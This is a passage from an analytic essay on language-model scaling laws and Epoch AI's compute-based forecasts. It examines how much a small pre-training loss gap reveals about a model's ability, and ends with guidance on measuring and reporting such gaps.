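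Post-training is a plausible reason. It can improve a model's work while making its output less like human text, and the scaling law describes only the base model. One reader made this criticism in 2023, arguing that imitation was a very inefficient way to train a capable system and that developers would switch to something better.

Reasoning and tools probably helped too. A model that writes out its reasoning can correct earlier mistakes, and one that can run its own code can detect when the code fails. In the judge's test, by contrast, an odd token still counts as evidence even if the model later corrects it. If a system can repair most of its errors, its horizon can grow much faster than its error rate falls.

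METR's figures don't separate these causes. Running a base model and its post-trained version on the same tasks, with and without tools, would help separate them, although base models are often bad at following the instructions these tasks require.

None of this refutes the upper bound. If systems reach human-level research with 10²⁸ FLOP, a bound of 10³⁵ will have been correct but nearly useless. The bound is wrong only if imitation takes more compute than the law predicts, or if a model whose papers pass as human still can't do the work. The forecast of dates is easier to test. Its median of 2029 depends on the 5/7 correction, a guess about how loose the bound is. The growth in METR's horizons suggests that the bound may be looser than Epoch AI assumed.

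### What Epoch AI kept

Epoch AI's next major essay on the subject, *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, kept the general framework but relied less on the judge. The essay, which Barnett wrote later in 2023, still treats compute as the main driver of progress and puts the chance of transformative AI before 2043 at 47%. To connect compute with ability, however, it cites Owen's finding that the loss predicted by a scaling law could account for models' average scores on broad sets of test questions. That method needs no judge, slowdown factor or required length, but it does need a benchmark that represents the work in question.

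Readers of the essay thought the direct approach's distribution was Barnett's own view and told him it was far too high. He answered that, partly because the direct approach gives only an upper bound, he centred his own estimate on about 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gave it a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. His overall forecast also allowed for regulation, wars and slow progress in robotics, none of which the interactive model includes.

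Epoch AI seems to have stopped developing the interactive model. It switched off the model's adjustable settings in March 2024, and the change log ends there. Besiroglu and colleagues published their re-fit a month later, and Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch intended to add it, but the page still cites the original scaling law as its source. Barnett had warned from the start that he thought the most likely outcome was that the approach would be useless for forecasting transformative AI.

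## What a small loss gap is worth

The direct approach gives estimates of billions of times GPT-4's compute. Developers usually consider smaller increases, such as training the next model with ten times as much compute as the last one. Scaling laws predict that this lowers the loss by only a few hundredths of a nat per token, and people who accept that prediction still disagree about what the improvement is worth.

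### From ten times the compute to a number of tokens

Suppose a developer trains one base model with 10²⁵ FLOP and a larger one with 10²⁶, splitting the compute optimally between parameters and data each time. Liu's version of the Hoffmann law, 1070/C^0.154, puts their losses 0.151 and 0.106 nats per token above the fitted floor of 1.69, at 1.841 and 1.796. The gap is 0.045 nats per token, or 2.4% of the smaller model's loss.

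A loss gap this small saves very little space in data compression. A 1,000-token text takes about 332 bytes when encoded using the smaller model's probabilities and 324 using the larger model's.

The gap looks bigger when compared with the distance from human text, which is 30% smaller for the larger model. To tell a model's text from human text with 99% confidence, an ideal judge needs about 30 tokens from the smaller model (4.503/0.151) and 42 from the larger. A judge who needs 50 times as much text, which is close to the median guess of Epoch's staff, needs about 1,500 and 2,100 tokens, or roughly 1,300 and 1,800 words.

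The re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues changes all of these numbers.

| | Hoffmann, 10²⁵ FLOP | Hoffmann, 10²⁶ FLOP | Re-fit, 10²⁵ FLOP | Re-fit, 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance above the fitted floor (nats per token) | 0.151 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| Loss (nats per token) | 1.841 | 1.796 | 1.912 | 1.880 |
| Tokens for an ideal judge, 99% confidence | 30 | 42 | 48 | 72 |
| Tokens for a judge 50 times slower | 1,500 | 2,100 | 2,400 | 3,600 |

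The re-fitted law predicts a smaller gap, 0.032 nats, but a larger benefit. Under it, the judge needs 1.5 times as many tokens for the larger model as for the smaller one, compared with 1.4 times under the original law. This is because the benefit depends on the gap as a share of the smaller model's distance, which is 34% under the re-fit and 30% under the original.

How much a measured loss gap matters depends on the entropy of the test text. Suppose two models have losses of 1.841 and 1.796. If the entropy is 1.75, the judge needs about twice as many tokens to tell the better model's text from real text as it needs for the worse model's. If the entropy is 1.60, it needs only about 1.2 times as many.

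### Reasons to think it is worth little

On these figures, a developer pays ten times as much for a model whose text goes unrecognized for 1.4 times as many tokens. At Epoch AI's 2023 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the two training runs cost $25 million and $250 million, and the slow judge needs about 600 more tokens to recognize text from the more expensive model. Further increases in compute reduce the loss by less each time. Under the Hoffmann law, the next tenfold increase lowers it by 0.032 nats and the one after that by 0.022.

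A LessWrong essay, *larger language models may disappoint you*, argues that a feasible increase in scale need not bring a meaningful increase in intelligence. It describes a scenario in which most of the abilities people want from artificial general intelligence appear only when the loss is very close to the entropy of text. Loss differences in that range could be so small that researchers would need much larger test sets to distinguish them from noise. More compute would then keep lowering the loss without producing those abilities. Getting within 0.001 nats of that entropy would take about 10³⁹ FLOP under the Hoffmann law and 10³⁶ under the re-fit.

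The factor of 1.4 measures imitation, though, and someone who needs a working program doesn't mind if an expert can tell that a model wrote it.

### Reasons to think it is worth a lot

Gwern Branwen argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about GPT-3, that a model needs the hardest abilities to remove the last fractions of a bit of loss. In his account, neural networks learn superficial patterns first because those are the easiest to represent. A network can lower its loss on sums by memorizing examples, but it can't memorize every sum in a huge collection of web text. After enough examples, the simplest way to predict the remaining sums is to do arithmetic. A small reduction in loss late in training could therefore reflect a more general ability than a large reduction early on.

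One result from Scheibner and colleagues fits this account. As their own 1.7-billion-parameter model trained, its loss at short contexts quickly came close to its final value, while its loss at long contexts improved much more slowly. The late gains were small and came mostly from better use of distant text. Using distant text is probably harder than learning to spell, but it isn't necessarily reasoning, and a model can also lower its loss late in training by memorizing more names and dates.

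The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is weak evidence about a single tenfold increase in compute, though people who expect a lot from small gaps also cite it. In the online discussion *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, one participant remarked that it isn't obvious from the scores that a model at 0.80 bits per character on a standard test text is useful when one at 0.90 is largely useless. But at 4.5 characters per token, that difference of 0.10 bits per character is about 0.31 nats per token, seven times the gap in our example. GPT-3 also has 117 times as many parameters as GPT-2.

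Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests that small changes in loss could be disproportionately valuable because the last few tokens a model gets wrong can determine whether it solves a hard problem. Long tasks increase this effect. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) argues that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete.

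The arithmetic is simple if each step succeeds independently with probability p and the model can't repair its mistakes. The model then completes half of all tasks with

ln 2 / (−ln p)

steps. At 99% accuracy per step, that is 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is 693.

Such an improvement may barely change the loss. Suppose one token in every hundred decides whether a step succeeds, and only one choice for that token is correct. Raising the model's probability for that choice from 0.90 to 0.99 lengthens the tasks it can complete from about 7 steps to 69, but lowers the average loss by less than 0.001 nats. A gap of 0.045 nats could include more than forty improvements of this size.

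But compounding alone doesn't refute the low estimate. If the error rate per step falls by 30%, in line with the distance from human text, the length of task a model can complete grows by a factor of 1.4. The factor is the same for the judge, because both lengths are inversely proportional to the error when it is small. The gap is worth more only if errors on the decisive steps fall faster than the average distance does. METR's time horizons have grown much faster than the distance has shrunk, but post-training and tools may explain that.

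### One average, many possible changes

The disagreement is therefore about which tokens improved, and the average doesn't show that. Each row of this table gives a loss gap of 0.045 nats.

| Share of tokens that improve | Increase in their probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.046 times | 50% to 52% |
| One in 10 | 1.57 times | 50% to 78% |
| One in 100 | 90 times | 1% to 90% |

In the first case, the larger model is slightly better at everything and may behave almost identically to the smaller one. In the last case, it has learned to predict things the smaller model nearly always got wrong.

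A gap of 0.045 nats per token can't be concentrated in far fewer tokens than that. If it all came from one token in a thousand, each of those tokens would have to become more than 10¹⁹ times as probable. But the loss can rise on some tokens while the average falls. If it falls by 1 nat on one token in ten and rises by 0.061 nats on each of the others, the gap is still 0.045 nats per token.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that models learn knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with those they use most often. If how often they use each chunk follows a power law, the average loss falls smoothly even though models learn each skill abruptly. They confirmed this prediction on toy datasets.

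In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in more than 110 realistic training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens. They tracked the loss on each token of a fixed test set and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. Typically, the loss on a token stayed high, dropped over a short interval and levelled off. After they aligned the drops by their midpoints, the shapes were very similar, so the tokens differed mainly in when the drop came. Replacing each token's drop with a common shape still reproduced the slope of the overall loss curve, whether they varied the number of training steps, the amount of data or the model size.

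On this evidence, the gap between two points on a scaling curve comes mainly from the tokens a model learns to predict between them. If the loss on each newly learned token drops by 3 nats (a made-up figure), then a gap of 0.045 nats corresponds to learning 1.5% of tokens.

Fitting an S-shaped curve partly assumes that the loss falls in one main drop. Real trajectories were noisy, and the loss on some tokens rose again. Two other results make the finding more convincing. The loss on a given token dropped at about the same time in three runs with different random seeds. And when Wang and colleagues included more training samples whose tokens the model was about to learn, the loss on test text fell 11% faster.

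In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models*, Hang, Yao and colleagues (2026) started training with smaller random parameters than usual and adjusted two parts of the architecture. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the changes they report add up to a loss about 0.08 nats lower, a gap not much larger than the one in our example.

Loss barely changed or rose slightly on most of the 4 billion test tokens, but it fell a lot on a minority. It fell most on moderately to highly difficult tokens, such as the steps of a short derivation that follow from earlier ones. It fell less on the most difficult tokens, because these were typically noisy fragments or rare symbols that neither model could predict.

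The gains on tests from this loss gap, which was nearly twice the size of ours, were just as uneven. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 2.7% to 7.6%, while the score on SocialIQA, a test of social common sense, rose only from 40.17% to 40.22%. The average over eight tests rose by 2.5 points.

Average loss can even fall while predictions of rare words get worse. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) tested an 85-million-parameter model with increasingly large vocabularies. As the vocabulary grew, loss fell on the 2,500 most frequent words and rose on the 20,000 rarest. The overall loss fell because frequent words make up most of any text.

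*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a more extreme result from Fang and colleagues, who classed 9% of tokens in ordinary text as key tokens. Models' perplexity on these tokens correlated at about −0.96 with their task scores, while perplexity on the other 91% had almost no correlation. If this were true in general, most of the tokens behind an average loss would be irrelevant to ability. But ordinary loss often predicts test scores quite well, so the result probably depends on the tasks and models that Fang and colleagues chose.

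### How well loss predicts ability

Barnett and Besiroglu named the relationship between loss and benchmark results as a subject for future research. An early example comes from 2022, when Chinchilla scored 7 to 8 points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, although DeepMind had used a similar amount of compute for both. The Hoffmann law predicts a loss gap of about 0.06 nats between them. At that rate, a gap of 0.045 nats would correspond to five or six points. The re-fitted law predicts a gap of only 0.026 nats, so 0.045 nats would correspond to about 13 points. Even for this pair, the number of points per nat is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

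Loss predicts ability fairly well across a wide range of models. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted test scores against training loss for Meta's LLaMA models, which have 7 to 65 billion parameters. On six tests of question answering and common sense, models of different sizes usually had similar scores when they had the same loss. However, early in training, while its loss was above 1.8, the largest model scored lower than smaller models with the same loss. This may be an artifact, because the data came from published charts whose curves may have been smoothed.

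*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* compared the average log-likelihoods of 1,018 models with their average scores on six benchmarks and found similar trends. The models that best predicted academic and scientific text also tended to do well on mathematics and academic knowledge, so a model's loss on the relevant kind of text may be more informative than its overall loss.

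Other studies found that models with the same loss can have different abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) trained models of different sizes on two artificial languages and on text from another model. It tested how well a simple classifier could solve tasks using the models' internal representations. At equal loss, larger models did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on the three kinds of data. All three are simpler than human text, so the size of the effect may not carry over to models trained on human text.

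*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. It fine-tuned each model on reasoning tasks. Lower pre-training loss usually led to better results, but in three of the five groups of models, a model with lower loss sometimes did worse than one with higher loss.

These findings are compatible with a strong overall correlation. A loss gap of half a nat can easily outweigh differences in size or training settings, but when two models are only 0.045 nats apart, those differences may matter just as much as the gap. A trend over a thousand models therefore doesn't guarantee that the model with the slightly lower loss will score higher.

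Compressed models are a useful test because each method starts from the same original. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compressed financial language models by several methods and measured their perplexity on Wikipedia text. Ranking the methods by perplexity gave the same order as ranking them by how much scores fell on classification tasks, but not by how much they fell on questions involving numbers. GPTQ and AWQ both store parameters in fewer bits, and GPTQ had better perplexity but did worse on every numerical test. Wanda, which removes parameters, kept much more of the model's classification ability than of its numerical ability.

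*Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found a similar problem with small models that could still write rare words but had lost the ability to define them. Perplexity clearly identified copies that were too damaged to use, but not the point at which a model lost the definitions. Tokens in a lost definition may become very improbable, but slightly better predictions of common tokens elsewhere can cancel out the effect on perplexity.

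Loss also depends on both a model's accuracy and its confidence. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, show that a more confident model has a lower perplexity only if its accuracy is high enough to match. Suppose one model answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.325 nats per question. Another model answers 92% correctly but always gives its answer a probability of 0.999. Its loss is 0.554 nats per question, because each mistake adds 6.9 nats to the total. Choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the less accurate one.

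They also prove that if a transformer of the kind they study predicts at least one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. This result doesn't show how often such sequences occur in real text, so the accuracy example is more useful in practice.

### Reading and reporting a gap

The right calculation depends on what someone wants to know.

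| Question | What to calculate | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which model predicts this kind of text better? | The loss gap and its standard error | Whether the order is the same on other text |
| How much longer could the better model's text go unrecognized? | The ratio of the two distances from human text, for several floors | The model's divergence from human text in the other direction, and the judge's skill |
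| Could a judge tell the two models apart? | The KL divergence between the models | Which model is better |
| How much compute would bring the same improvement? | The compute multiplier from a scaling law | Whether the law fits these models |
| Is the better model more capable? | Scores on the tasks of interest | Performance on other tasks |

The compute multiplier is useful for comparing training methods. Hang and colleagues, for example, describe their improvement as equivalent to a 79% larger model. But the multiplier depends on the scaling law. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, lowering the loss by 0.045 nats takes ten times the compute under the Hoffmann law and about 38 times under the re-fit.

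Anyone who publishes a loss gap should name the test text and its date, the context length, the tokenizers and the numerical precision, so that someone else can repeat the measurement. They should give the gap in both bits per byte and nats per token, with a standard error based on the variation between documents. They should also give separate gaps for the kinds of text that matter to the intended use.

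To show how concentrated the improvement is, researchers can report the share of tokens that improved, the share that got worse, and the gap for common and rare words separately. They could also report how much of the gap comes from the 1% of tokens with the largest gains. That figure can be too high, because picking the largest gains also picks the largest chance differences. Fehlauer and colleagues found that predictions of rare tokens vary a lot between random seeds. A safer method is to choose the tokens using one pair of training runs and measure their gains on another pair with different seeds.

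Researchers can separate confidence from accuracy by adjusting each model's temperature to minimize its loss on some spare text, then measuring the gap again on the test text. In the yes-or-no example, the best adjustment lowers the second model's confidence from 0.999 to 0.92. Its loss falls from 0.554 to 0.279, below the first model's 0.325. If a gap mostly disappears after this adjustment, the model with the lower original loss had more suitable confidence, but its predictions were otherwise not much better.

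Several common mistakes leave recognizable signs in the results.

| Mistake | Likely sign |
|---|---|
| Comparing losses per token from different tokenizers | The gap shrinks or reverses in bits per byte |
| Testing on a model's training data | The gap shrinks on newly published text, or the model's loss is much better than its benchmark scores would suggest |
| Giving the models different amounts of context | The gap shrinks when both models predict the same tokens from equally long preceding text |
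| Relying on one mixture of texts | The gap changes sign between kinds of text |
| Testing on too little text | The gap changes sign between random halves of the documents |
| Treating a post-trained model as a base model | Its loss on human text is higher than its base model's, but its task scores are better |

A wrong estimate of the entropy of human text leaves no such sign. Claims that depend on the estimate, such as how many tokens a judge would need to tell the texts apart, should therefore include a range calculated from several plausible values for the entropy.
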